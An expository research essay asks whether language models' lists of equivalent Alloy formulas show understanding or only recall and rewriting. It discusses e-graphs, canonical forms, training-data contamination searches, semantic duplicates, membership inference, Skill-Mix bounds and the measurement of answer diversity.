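A person searching by hand can easily miss a short route. A program that applies one rule after another can miss it too, because an early rewrite may remove the expression that a later rule needs. Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every version in an e-graph, which *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) defines as a set of classes, each containing equivalent expressions.

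*Typed Flexible-Arity Slotted E-Graphs* (Wu and Sullivan, 2026) illustrates the method with `a × 2` and `a + a`. When the program applies the rule that these are equal, it adds `a + a` to the class that already contains `a × 2`. Any larger expression that includes this class then covers both versions, so the program doesn't need a separate copy of the larger expression for each. The program continues until the rules produce nothing new or it reaches a limit on time or memory. Two formulas that end up in the same class are equal under the rules.

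An e-graph can also provide a sequence of rewrites that turns one expression into another. According to *Small Proofs from Congruence Closure* (2022), programs record which equality justified each link inside a class, and following the links between two expressions gives a proof that they are equal. The first proof found this way may be longer than necessary, so finding the fewest rewrites takes a further search.

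Commutative operators can make an e-graph very large. A formula in Wu and Sullivan's paper implies that ten conditions joined by "and" would require 57,002 separate "and" nodes if the program stored every order and grouping. Wu and Sullivan therefore store the conditions as an unordered set, which combines a canonical form with a search.

Wu and Sullivan tested their program on 61,598 pairs of Alloy formulas, each made up of a student's answer and a reference solution with a different structure. It recognised 4,088 correct answers as equivalent to the reference, compared with 2,160 for simpler programs that mainly standardise variable names. It did not treat any wrong answer as equivalent to a reference solution. The pairs include wrong answers, so 4,088 out of 61,598 is not a success rate.

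If an e-graph fails to connect two formulas, they may still be equivalent, since the rules may be incomplete or the search may have stopped too early. No set of rules can solve this problem completely. A canonical form that worked for all formulas would provide a mechanical test of equivalence, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such test exists even for ordinary first-order logic. The Alloy Analyzer is therefore still needed to look for situations where one formula is true and the other is false.

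### Which rules count as trivial?

R1's list contains eleven formulas, or nine, or two, or one, depending on which differences we choose to ignore. The same problem arises on a much larger scale in the work of Wang and colleagues, whose program RexGen generates Alloy expressions systematically. They gave it one set and one relation and asked for every expression with up to seven nodes:

| Method of removing equivalent expressions | Expressions left |
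|---|---|
| None | 17,109 |
| Rules for order and grouping | 11,191 |
| About 40 more rules | 1,464 |
| Comparison by the Alloy Analyzer | 771 |

Each of the 771 expressions that really differed could be written in about 22 ways on average. The rules alone removed 96% of the duplicates in less than a second. Wang and colleagues found many of these rules by having the Analyzer search for likely equivalences, which they then checked by hand. Most of the rules depend only on an expression's shape or on what kinds of object it contains. The expressions are short and have no quantifiers, so the percentage may not hold for complete formulas, but it shows how much variety a fixed list of rules can produce.

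The right set of rules depends on the purpose. Barros and colleagues also reduce students' answers to canonical forms by sorting the sides of commutative operators, standardising the direction of comparisons and replacing variable names. They leave out De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (P and Q)" into "not P or not Q", because a hint should refer to something close to what the student wrote. With the rules they name, R1's list would contain nine different formulas.

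To find out whether a model understands a property, we should instead count a rule as trivial if a program can apply it without any information about which graphs satisfy the property. All the rules in the table for R1's list meet this standard, and so does the one-point rule. Some people will find this standard too strict, since a student who could apply all these rules correctly would know a fair amount of logic. A reasonable compromise is to report the count after each rule, as in that table, so readers can see which rules remove most of the variety.

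### A proposed baseline

One could judge a model's list directly by comparing it with a list from a program that only rewrites formulas. The program would start with one correct formula and a fixed set of rules, but no examples of graphs and no description of the property.

Even a very small version would do well. Suppose the program starts with `all n: Node | n not in n.^link` and has only the rules for membership, emptiness, the order of `&` and the movement of "not". It can write the condition in seven ways:

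```
n not in n.^link
no n & n.^link               no n.^link & n
(n & n.^link) = none         (n.^link & n) = none
#(n & n.^link) = 0           #(n.^link & n) = 0
```

Each of these can follow `all n: Node |`. Its negation can follow either `no n: Node |` or `not some n: Node |`. This makes 21 correct formulas, one more than the models were asked for in the 2025 experiment. Starting from the same formula, R1 wrote 14 correct answers and o3-mini wrote 13.

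Most of the necessary software already exists. *Automated Model Repair for Alloy* (Wang, Sullivan and Khurshid, 2018) describes ARepair, which repairs faulty specifications without a language model. It generates possible replacements for the faulty part, uses RexGen's rules to discard equivalent ones, and tries the rest until the specification passes its tests. It also simplifies the result, for example by shortening `to - none.eats` to `to`, because `none.eats` is always empty. ARepair fixed 28 of 38 faulty specifications.

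A fair test would set the rules before anyone looked at the model's answers. The rules in the table for R1's list would not qualify, because they were chosen to fit that list. RexGen's rules would be a better starting point because they are older than both models, but the tester would have to add rules for quantifiers. The program and the model would then each produce twenty formulas of similar length for every property. The tester would compare how many different forms each produced and the fewest rewrites needed to turn one form into another.

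If the program's lists were as varied as the model's, the variety would not be evidence for or against understanding, and only the model's first correct formula would still need explaining. If the model wrote formulas that the program could not reach, they might reflect knowledge of what the property means, but the tester would first have to rule out that the program lacked a rule or that the model had copied a published formula.

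## Could the answers have been in the training data?

It is easy to find published formulas for most of the eleven properties in the 2025 experiment. Alloy comes with a library of ready-made definitions, and the Alloy documentation lists reflexive, irreflexive, symmetric, antisymmetric, transitive and acyclic relations among them. Teachers also put exercises and slides online. Brown University's *Problem 1* is a homework exercise that defines eight properties of relations in one line each, and HASLab's *mastering alloy*, a set of slides from a Portuguese research laboratory, includes a definition of an acyclic relation. Between them they cover six of the eleven properties:

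| Property | Published formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | `no ^r & iden` | HASLab |
| Transitive | `r.r in r` | Brown University |
| Irreflexive | `no iden & r` | Brown University |
| Symmetric | `~r in r` | Brown University |
| Functional (at most one outgoing arrow) | `~r.r in iden` | Brown University |
| Function (exactly one outgoing arrow) | `~r.r in iden` together with `univ in r.univ` | Brown University |

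Here `univ` is the set of all objects, so `univ in r.univ` means every object has at least one outgoing arrow. With `r` renamed to `link`, HASLab's formula is identical to R1's first answer for an acyclic graph.

Formulas with variables were public too. Hong and colleagues introduce their method with an example in which ChatGPT defined an irreflexive relation as `all s: S | s not in s.r`. Two years earlier, Macedo and Cunha (2023) had used `all r:Router | r not in r.adj` in their slides *Teaching Alloy with Alloy4Fun* to state that no router is adjacent to itself. The two formulas differ only in the names they use. The slides also give a version without variables, `no iden & adj :> Router`, where `:>` keeps only the arrows that end in a router.

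The library's nearest match for Connex, in which any two elements have an arrow in at least one direction, is the predicate `complete`. It covers only pairs of different elements, whereas the experiment's reference formula also requires every element to point to itself. A model that copied the library would therefore wrongly omit this requirement, but a model could also make the same mistake by reading "every pair" as "every pair of different elements". None of these sources defines Circular, the least standard of the eleven properties. o3-mini did badly on Circular, as expected if it was recalling answers, but its worst score was on reflexivity, which is in the library.

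### Student answers on Alloy4Fun

A much larger collection of formulas comes from Alloy4Fun, a website where students practise Alloy. As Macedo, Cunha and colleagues explain in *Sharing and Learning Alloy on the Web* (2019), the teacher describes a property in English and stores a secret formula for it. The student fills in an empty predicate, and the Analyzer checks whether it is equivalent to the secret formula. Hong and colleagues later gave the models almost the same task and checked the answers in the same way.

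In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) analysed 97,755 submissions to the site, covering 183 exercises. The 23,694 correct submissions contained 4,462 different texts, or about 25 for each of the 176 exercises that anyone solved. This figure exaggerates the variety because they standardised only the formatting. For example, two answers that differ only in the order of two sides count as different.

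Some of the variety was more substantial. For each exercise, Jovanovic and Sullivan compared the most common correct answer with the teacher's formula. The students' answer used more quantification in 55 cases (about 30%), usually with one quantifier inside another, and less in 21 cases. For about a quarter of the exercises in first-order logic, no student submitted the teacher's version. Public data therefore already contained correct answers to the same exercise with different quantifier structures, the kind of variety that Hong and colleagues found noteworthy.

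Most of the exercises are about subjects such as trash bins, classrooms and trains. The closest match to the 2025 experiment is a group of eight exercises called "graphs". *Experiences on Teaching Alloy with an Automated Assessment Platform* (Macedo, Cunha and colleagues, 2021) describes them as covering "several standard properties of unlabeled graphs". Graph terms often have direct equivalents for relations. For example, according to the Alloy documentation, an undirected graph is a symmetric relation and a graph without self-loops is an irreflexive one. Some overlap with the eleven properties is therefore very likely, but eight exercises cannot cover all of them. The data are free to download, so anyone can check the exact overlap.

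The dates also allow for copying. The *Alloy4Fun Dataset for 2020/21* (2021), which includes the graph exercises, appeared in April 2021, nearly four years before o3-mini and R1. The *Alloy4Fun Dataset for 2024/25* (2025) has about 185,000 entries, 3,382 of them for the graph exercises. It came out in October 2025, too late for either model but early enough for some of their successors.

Publication does not prove that a developer used the data for training. The submissions are in large data files in a research archive, and a program that collects ordinary web pages may never have downloaded them. If a model was trained on them, it could easily have learned the students' mistakes along with their solutions, because only about a quarter of the submissions are correct. The files record the result of each check, but they label a correct answer "unsatisfiable", because the Analyzer found no counterexample.

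Students' mistakes might be better evidence of copying than their correct answers. Jovanovic and Sullivan found 565 wrong formulas that students submitted at least ten times each. For the requirement that components with dangerous parts are dangerous, 20 students wrote `c.parts in Dangerous` (all the parts are dangerous) where they needed `some c.parts & Dangerous` (at least one is). If a model repeated many of the rarer mistakes word for word, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Common mistakes are less informative, since a model could make them for the same reasons students do.

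### Ways to search a training corpus

Whether a search finds a formula in a model's training data depends on what counts as a match. The simplest searches look for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI looked for test questions using runs of 13 tokens in GPT-3's data and runs of 50 characters in GPT-4's. Neither method could find the formula `all s: S | s->s not in r` standing alone, even if the data contained an exact copy, because it has only 24 characters, and only 11 tokens if each word and symbol counts as one. The two-variable version has 16 tokens, which is long enough for the 13-token search, but that search would miss a copy with `t` changed to `u` because the change breaks every run of 13.

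Researchers can search for shorter strings if they have the whole corpus. Infini-gram, a search tool for very large text collections, keeps a sorted index of every position in the text, so it can quickly count exact matches of any length. OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to link passages in an Olmo model's answer to documents containing the same words in the model's training data, which its developers publish. These tools would find `no iden & r` in an open corpus. But they would miss `no iden & link` unless someone also searched for it, and a very short string such as `all s: S |` would match so many formulas that the result would mean little.

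A program that compares syntax trees instead of text can ignore differences in names. It would match `all s: S | s->s not in r` with `all n: Node | n->n not in link`, but not with the equivalent `no n: Node | n->n in link`, which has a different tree. It also has to parse what it compares, so it would miss definitions in English or ordinary mathematical notation.

Riddell and colleagues used this approach in 2024 on Python exercises from two popular benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, with software that teachers use to detect plagiarism. They found that models scored higher on exercises with close matches in the training data. It is hard to tell from this whether the matches helped, because easy exercises tend to appear more often online and models are also more likely to solve them without having seen them. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from the programming contest site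 CodeForces were more likely to have a match.

For Alloy, one could go further by extracting every formula from the corpus, reducing each to a canonical form, and looking up the model's answers in the resulting index. *Alloy4Fun Semantic Entries* already does something similar for student answers. It standardises variable names and the order of commutative operators, which reduces about 51,000 attempts to about 17,000 forms. It then uses the Analyzer to group these by meaning, which leaves about 7,000 groups. It does not include the graph exercises, so someone would have to process them separately.

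As with R1's list, the result depends on the choice of rules. With enough rules, all correct formulas for irreflexivity become one entry, so a match shows only that the property appeared somewhere in the corpus. A useful index would therefore store each formula at several levels of standardisation. Recall would be a good explanation if most of a model's answers matched after renaming variables. If they matched only after many rewrites, the corpus would have supplied a starting point but not the answers.

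The broadest method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces for texts, with similar lists for texts with similar content. A program finds the training items closest to a test item, and a second language model checks whether their content is the same. This can match a formula to an English sentence, or a Python function to one written differently. The search can miss relevant items that rank too low in similarity, and the second model can make mistakes.

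### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues used this method to search for what they call semantic duplicates. A training item is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Its official solution keeps a separate list of the items still to be processed, while a function in the training data does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two functions have very little text in common.

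Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data. They included all the data from the later stages of training, in which the model learns to follow instructions and solve problems, but only a random 1% of the data from the first stage. For each test item in MBPP and CodeForces, they took up to 100 candidates per dataset from the closest 0.1% of training items. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the candidates, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash accepted.

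Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. Search depth mattered a lot, since the closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because they searched so little of the first-stage data and the judge missed some duplicates that they had labelled themselves. But false alarms can also greatly inflate the share of items with at least one duplicate. The first judge accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, if its errors were independent, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false duplicate more than 99% of the time. The CodeForces figure therefore depends heavily on the second check. The MBPP figure is safer, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

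Standard filters caught very few of the duplicates:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shared characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13 shared tokens (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filters | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filters | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The combined row includes other methods, such as a comparison of code structure for MBPP. The filters probably work better on raw data than these numbers suggest, because Olmo's developers had already filtered many of the obvious copies out of the corpus. But for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the training data still contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items. The developers have since fixed this.

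### Does training on duplicates help with other questions?

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they affect a model's scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested their effect. They split each benchmark in half and gave Olmo 3 additional training on duplicates of one half, together with step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves, "seen" and "unseen", and on a control benchmark of different questions from a related area. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, the model has improved at that benchmark without improving much at the wider skill, which the researchers call shallow generalisation.

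The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MuSR consists of stories that require several steps of reasoning, such as murder mysteries.

| Benchmark and training data | Before training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
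| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, the score on the unseen half rose by more than 20 points, as much as on the seen half. The gain was the same whether the model trained on exact copies or on new stories with a similar structure. Training on texts that were merely close to MuSR items in the embedding search barely changed the score, which suggests that a similar topic was not enough to raise it.

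The other two benchmarks don't fit the pattern as well. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one combination of changes to the puzzles lowered the score to about 28%. Many of the supposedly unseen puzzles also had exact copies in Olmo 3's original data. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so this could be chance. They also raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by nearly 12 points, which is the opposite of shallow generalisation because HumanEval is a different set of programming exercises.

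The case for shallow generalisation therefore rests mainly on MuSR, whose control benchmark is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%. A test that is far too hard for a model may not show a real improvement in its reasoning. The control for ZebraLogic is also weak, because it consists of science questions instead of logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and recommend choosing controls on which the model scores well above chance. Some of the improvement may also come from Claude's worked solutions, since the researchers found that a better teacher model led to larger gains.

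Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic amount of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP exercise. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training after replacing 500 of those examples with four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored higher on the unseen half than those trained without them, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. Part of Olmo 3's difference arose because the model without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

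If Alloy works like MuSR, searching the corpus for one property at a time is not enough. Exercises on symmetric, transitive and irreflexive relations all ask for short conditions on one relation, and a model trained on these might do better on Connex even if Connex was not in its data. This would be closer to recombination, and calling it memorisation would be misleading because the model would have learned something that works for new questions. It is unclear how far this learning extends. Alloy4Fun's data would suit it well, since they contain many students' versions of the same formula.

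### Copying by current models

Spiesberger and colleagues experimented with small models, but there is also evidence about much larger ones. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, asked 13 models to write whole software projects from a description, without internet access. Each of the 186 tasks comes from a public project on GitHub, so the original code may have been in the training data. To look for copying, Ding and colleagues split the model's code into all its overlapping runs of 12 tokens and calculated

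containment = (runs that also occur in the original code) / (all runs in the model's code)

Three Claude models produced by far the most overlap:

| Model | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |

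The other eight models never exceeded 50%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's highest figure was 14.4%. Programmers write some standard passages the same way, but that can't plausibly explain a 98% overlap across a whole project. Some current models can evidently reproduce long stretches of public code from a description of what it does, which is harder than remembering a one-line Alloy formula.

However, high containment did not guarantee success, which requires a project to pass every hidden test. On tasks with more than 50% containment, Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than on the rest, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. With only 24 to 30 tasks in each high-containment group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. We also can't tell whether a model that copied a project could have written it without copying.

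Low containment is just as hard to interpret, because a model can copy a formula but change the names in it. Renaming one variable in the two-variable formula for irreflexivity would lower its containment from 100% to zero, although the formula would still be essentially a copy.

### When the training data are secret

Ding and colleagues could compare the models' code with the original projects because they knew which projects to look at, but they could not check whether those projects were in the training data. The Alloy experiment has the same problem. OpenAI has not published o3-mini's training data, and DeepSeek has not published R1's, although anyone can download R1 itself. A researcher could repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 and search its training data for each answer, but this would not show how o3-mini or R1 arrived at theirs.

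When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to rely on indirect tests. One is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training on a text usually raises the probabilities of that text's tokens, so a tester can calculate the probability the model assigns to the whole text and compare it with a threshold.

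This evidence is weak for Alloy formulas. A short formula provides only a few probabilities, and some of them would be high anyway. After `all s: S | s->s not in`, a model that was not trained on the formula should still give `r` a high probability, because `r` is the only relation in the file. The tester also needs to know what score a text outside the training data would get. A fair comparison is hard to find for a textbook property, because any natural formula for it may already be online. Some companies don't let users see the probabilities.

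Spiesberger and colleagues point out that tests for memorisation usually depend on matching exact text, so they are unlikely to detect the effect of training on semantic duplicates (the same content in different words). If a model had learned irreflexivity from `no iden & r`, for example, a test of `all s: S | s->s not in r` might wrongly suggest that it had seen nothing relevant. A model may assign a formula a high probability because it has seen that exact formula, or many similar ones, or because it has worked out what should come next. Retraining the model without the formula would better distinguish these explanations, but outsiders cannot retrain a closed model.

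## Does a large number of answers count against memorisation?

A training corpus, even a secret one, holds a limited number of answers, as does Block's table of conversations. If a tester can ask for far more answers than the corpus holds, a model that succeeds often enough must be producing some that were not in it. This is the best argument for treating many correct answers as evidence against memorisation, and Yu, Kaur and colleagues quantify it in *SKILL-MIX* (2023).

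### What a corpus can contain

Yu and colleagues collected 101 language skills that Wikipedia describes, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P). They also chose 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picks *k* skills and one topic at random, and the model has to write a text about the topic that illustrates all *k* skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences.

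With *N* skills and *T* topics, there are C(*N*,*k*) × *T* possible tasks, where C(*N*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* skills out of *N*. Suppose that an average skill appears in a fraction *p*<sub>s</sub> of the sentences in the training data and an average topic in a fraction *p*<sub>t</sub>. If skills and topics occur independently, the chance that a sentence contains one particular combination is *p*<sub>s</sub><sup>*k*</sup> × *p*<sub>t</sub>. A corpus of *L* sentences then contains at most about this many texts that match any of the tasks:

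*p*<sub>s</sub><sup>*k*</sup> × *p*<sub>t</sub> × C(*N*,*k*) × *T* × *L*

If the model earns full marks on a share α<sub>*k*</sub> of the tasks, it can handle about α<sub>*k*</sub> × C(*N*,*k*) × *T* combinations. Dividing both numbers by C(*N*,*k*) × *T* gives a simple test. Yu and colleagues require

α<sub>*k*</sub> > (3/2) × *p*<sub>s</sub><sup>*k*</sup> × *p*<sub>t</sub> × *L*

which means that more than a third of the model's successful combinations are absent from the corpus.

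They estimated the quantities from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. After they removed the 17 most common skills, *p*<sub>s</sub> was at most 0.0144, *p*<sub>t</sub> at most 0.0022 and *L* at most 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave these results:

| Skills combined | Limit on the share of tasks the corpus covers | Score needed to pass | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
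| 4 | none (the formula gives 4.7) | – | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.08 |

The corpus could contain every combination of four skills several times, so even a high score doesn't rule out memorisation. GPT-4 was the only model in the study to pass with five and six skills. The result is now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

The margin at five skills is small. Yu and colleagues graded 100 combinations, and if they simply dropped those with a common skill, only about 39 would have remained. A score of 0.12 would then represent about five successes. The limit also rises in proportion to corpus size. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, put it at 11% for a corpus of two trillion tokens and noted that GPT-4 may have had more. Twice as much text would raise the limit above GPT-4's score.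 At six skills, the corpus would need to be more than thirty times larger than that to explain the result.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models can learn to combine skills in general. They trained a small model, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, on about 14,000 texts that each illustrated one, two or three skills, then tested it on skills it had never seen combined. Its success rate at combining three of these skills rose from 4% to 37%, and at combining four from 1% to 9%, although no training text combined four.

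### Where the frequencies stop multiplying

The limit depends on the assumption that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. If five skills always appeared together, the frequency of the whole set would be 0.0144 instead of 0.0144<sup>5</sup>. The corpus would then contain each combination about 1.6 million times, instead of the 0.07 times given by the original formula. But it is implausible that a random mixture of skills from rhetoric, logic and everyday physics would always appear together.

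A model that has seen one way of writing a logical property has probably seen others, so we can't multiply the versions' frequencies to estimate the chance that it has seen them all. A textbook that defines an irreflexive relation may well print a version with a variable beside one without, and students on Alloy4Fun had submitted about 25 correct texts per exercise.

It also matters whether the model chooses the combinations itself. In the Skill-Mix test a program chooses them, so the model cannot avoid unfamiliar ones. Hong and colleagues let the models decide which twenty formulas to write, so a model could have limited itself to ones it knew.

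Multiplication can even help the rewriting explanation. Suppose a model has stored only the two-variable formula for irreflexivity, `all x, y: S | x->y in r implies x != y`, and can make five changes to it:

| What can change | Stored formula | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | `all` | `no`, with the condition negated |
| Connective | `implies` | `or`, with the part about the arrow negated |
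| Order of the two parts | arrow first | comparison first |
| Arrow | `x->y in r` | `y in x.r` |
| Comparison | `x != y` | `y != x` |

(With `implies`, changing the order means using contraposition.) The choices are independent, so the model can write 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 formulas, all correct. Taking every alternative gives `no x, y: S | not (y != x or y not in x.r)`, which looks very different from the original.

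Five independent two-way choices give 32 combinations, which is enough to fill a list of twenty answers, and a sixth choice would double that number. Because the number grows so quickly, it is implausible that a corpus contains every combination, but a very small number of rules can produce them all.

### How much should a list change our minds?

Bayes' rule makes this more precise. To compare understanding with rewriting, we multiply the odds we gave them beforehand by a ratio:

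odds after = odds before × P(list | understanding) / P(list | rewriting)

P(list | rewriting) is the probability that a model would produce such a list if it were only rewriting. The list is evidence for understanding only to the extent that rewriting would be less likely than understanding to produce it.

Take a list with fifteen correct formulas out of twenty, and suppose that we start out thinking the four explanations equally likely. The probabilities in the middle column are invented for illustration:

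| Explanation | Before | Chance of producing such a list | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 25% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Rewriting | 25% | 0.5 | 30% |
| Recombination | 25% | 0.5 | 30% |
| Understanding | 25% | 0.6 | 36% |

The list nearly rules out recall, but it barely helps to distinguish between the other three explanations. The odds of understanding over rewriting rise only from 1 to 1.2. They would rise to 10 if rewriting had only a 0.06 chance of producing the list. Nobody has measured this probability for the Alloy lists, but running the rewriting program proposed earlier as a baseline would give an estimate.

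Fourteen of the fifteen correct formulas may be edits of the first, so it would be a mistake to multiply by 1.2 once for each formula and conclude that the odds are about 15 to 1 in favour of understanding.

### When a model gives only a few answers

If a model kept writing the same formula, we might conclude that it knew no other way to state the property. Hou and Tang tested this kind of inference in *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), using puzzles for which they knew every solution. In their main task, the model must match five entities with five values. A list of exclusions, such as "E1 is not in V2", leaves two, four or six solutions, and the model may give any of them. Hou and Tang sent each puzzle to each model 32 times in separate requests.

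They measured the variety of the valid answers by their breadth:

breadth = 1 / (*B* × Σ *q*(*w*)<sup>2</sup>)

*B* is the number of solutions, *q*(*w*) is the share of valid answers that give solution *w*, and the sum covers all solutions. When there are six solutions, breadth is 100% if the model gives them equally often and 17% if it gives only one. If one solution makes up 60% of the valid answers and the other five make up 8% each, breadth is 43%, as if the model used about two and a half of the six equally.

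For puzzles with six solutions, each model's most frequent answer, which Hou and Tang call its default, made up 58–72% of the valid answers. If the models had chosen at random, the top answer would have made up about 26%. Hou and Tang then added facts that ruled out all but one solution. The models found the remaining solution 95–100% of the time on average, including solutions that had made up only 4–10% of their answers before the facts were added. This shows that the models could find the rare solutions, but not that they had considered them when they gave their defaults, because the extra facts also make a puzzle easier.

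On new puzzles, 63–69% of the defaults matched the first solution that a simple search would find if it started with the entity that had the fewest possible values. Random choice would match 21%. Hou and Tang found that asking the models to choose at random changed breadth by no more than two points, while shuffling the labels and facts in the puzzle instead raised it by 28–39 points. The main models also shared a default on 63–81% of the puzzles, compared with about 30% by chance. Two models may therefore write the same Alloy formula because they have similar defaults, not necessarily because both copied it from the same page.

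Training can make a model's answers less varied. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for correct answers. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rewarding the Rare* how this tends to concentrate a model on a few solution patterns. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured its chance of solving a problem at least once in a given number of attempts, averaged over limits of 1 to 256. The result was 0.30 before reinforcement learning, 0.27 after the ordinary kind, and 0.34 after a version that gave extra credit for correct solutions with rare strategies. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train R1, so a short list from R1 could reflect its training more than the limits of its knowledge. But reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, because Hou and Tang found strong defaults in a version of Olmo 3 that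 had not yet gone through it.

### Counting strategies instead of answers

Researchers in mathematics education have long had to decide what they can infer about a student from the number of answers the student gives. In a multiple-solution task, a student solves one problem in as many ways as possible. Roza Leikin's *Exploring Mathematical Creativity Using Multiple Solution Tasks* (2009) sets out a way to measure creativity with such tasks. The usual scoring gives separate marks for fluency (the number of correct solutions), flexibility (how much the solutions differ in approach) and originality (how rare they are among other people's solutions). In *Using Multiple Solution Tasks for the Evaluation of Students' Problem-Solving Performance*, Levav-Waynberg and Leikin use these marks only for creativity, and assess knowledge of geometry by whether the solutions are correct and how well they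 connect.

R1's list for an acyclic graph would score well on fluency because it has eleven correct formulas, but poorly on flexibility because routine rules reduce them to two forms. To score originality, we would need a comparison group, and the students on Alloy4Fun would be a natural choice.

Flexibility depends on a judgement about what counts as a different approach. Hu and colleagues give the example of *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0. Two people who apply the quadratic formula have used the same strategy even if they show different numbers of steps, while someone who factors the left side into (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) has used a different one.

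In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to four language models. They took 80 American competition problems and sorted the solutions people had posted on the website Art of Problem Solving into 217 strategies, grouping solutions that relied on the same decisive step. One problem is to count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. Some people add up three cases, one for each possible colour of the leftover cube. Others notice that putting the leftover cube on top pairs each tower with exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so there are 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260 towers.

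When Yang and colleagues asked for one solution, the models solved 95–100% of the problems. They then asked for several distinct strategies, in one request per problem:

| Model | Valid strategies | In the human set | Not in the human set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 128 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| All four together | 225 | 175 | 50 |

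Each model had nearly perfect accuracy but found fewer strategies than the human set contains. The comparison is not quite fair, since many people contributed to the website and each model answered only once. Together, the four models found slightly more strategies than the people did. Repeating the request added more strategies, but fewer each time. On a subset of 20 problems, the combined total rose from 144 strategies to 167 after a second run and 177 after a third.

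Yang and colleagues count the 50 strategies as new only because they did not find them on the website, and they warn that their human set is incomplete. They also note that the problems and common solutions are public, so the models may have memorised some of them.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, found that on average 24% of the models' correct solutions did not fit into any group of human solutions (14–32%, depending on the model), while 31% of the human solutions matched no model's solution. Petrov and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of new mathematics, because their human set "is not exhaustive". In number theory, for example, the models often used obscure techniques from the literature that were missing from the human set. An unusual answer can therefore still come from memory. Likewise, an Alloy formula that no student has submitted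 could be one the model learned from a research paper.

### One list or separate requests?

Petrov and colleagues also compared two ways of getting varied solutions. When they sampled four solutions to each problem separately, the models used an average of 1.78 different methods. When they asked for several methods in one request, the average rose to 2.39, but the typical model's accuracy fell by 11 points.

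The two ways of asking produced almost unrelated rankings of the models, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The ranking from single requests had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking of how well the models could use a particular technique when told to. A model can therefore be good at producing alternatives on demand and still give much the same answer every time someone asks for only one.

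For the Alloy experiment, asking for a list of twenty answers is a better test of whether a model can produce alternatives than making twenty separate requests. With separate requests, a model with one stored formula could recall it correctly each time, so twenty successes would not be twenty independent signs of understanding. Separate requests would prevent a model from editing its earlier answers, although a reasoning model may still draft and revise several versions before it replies.

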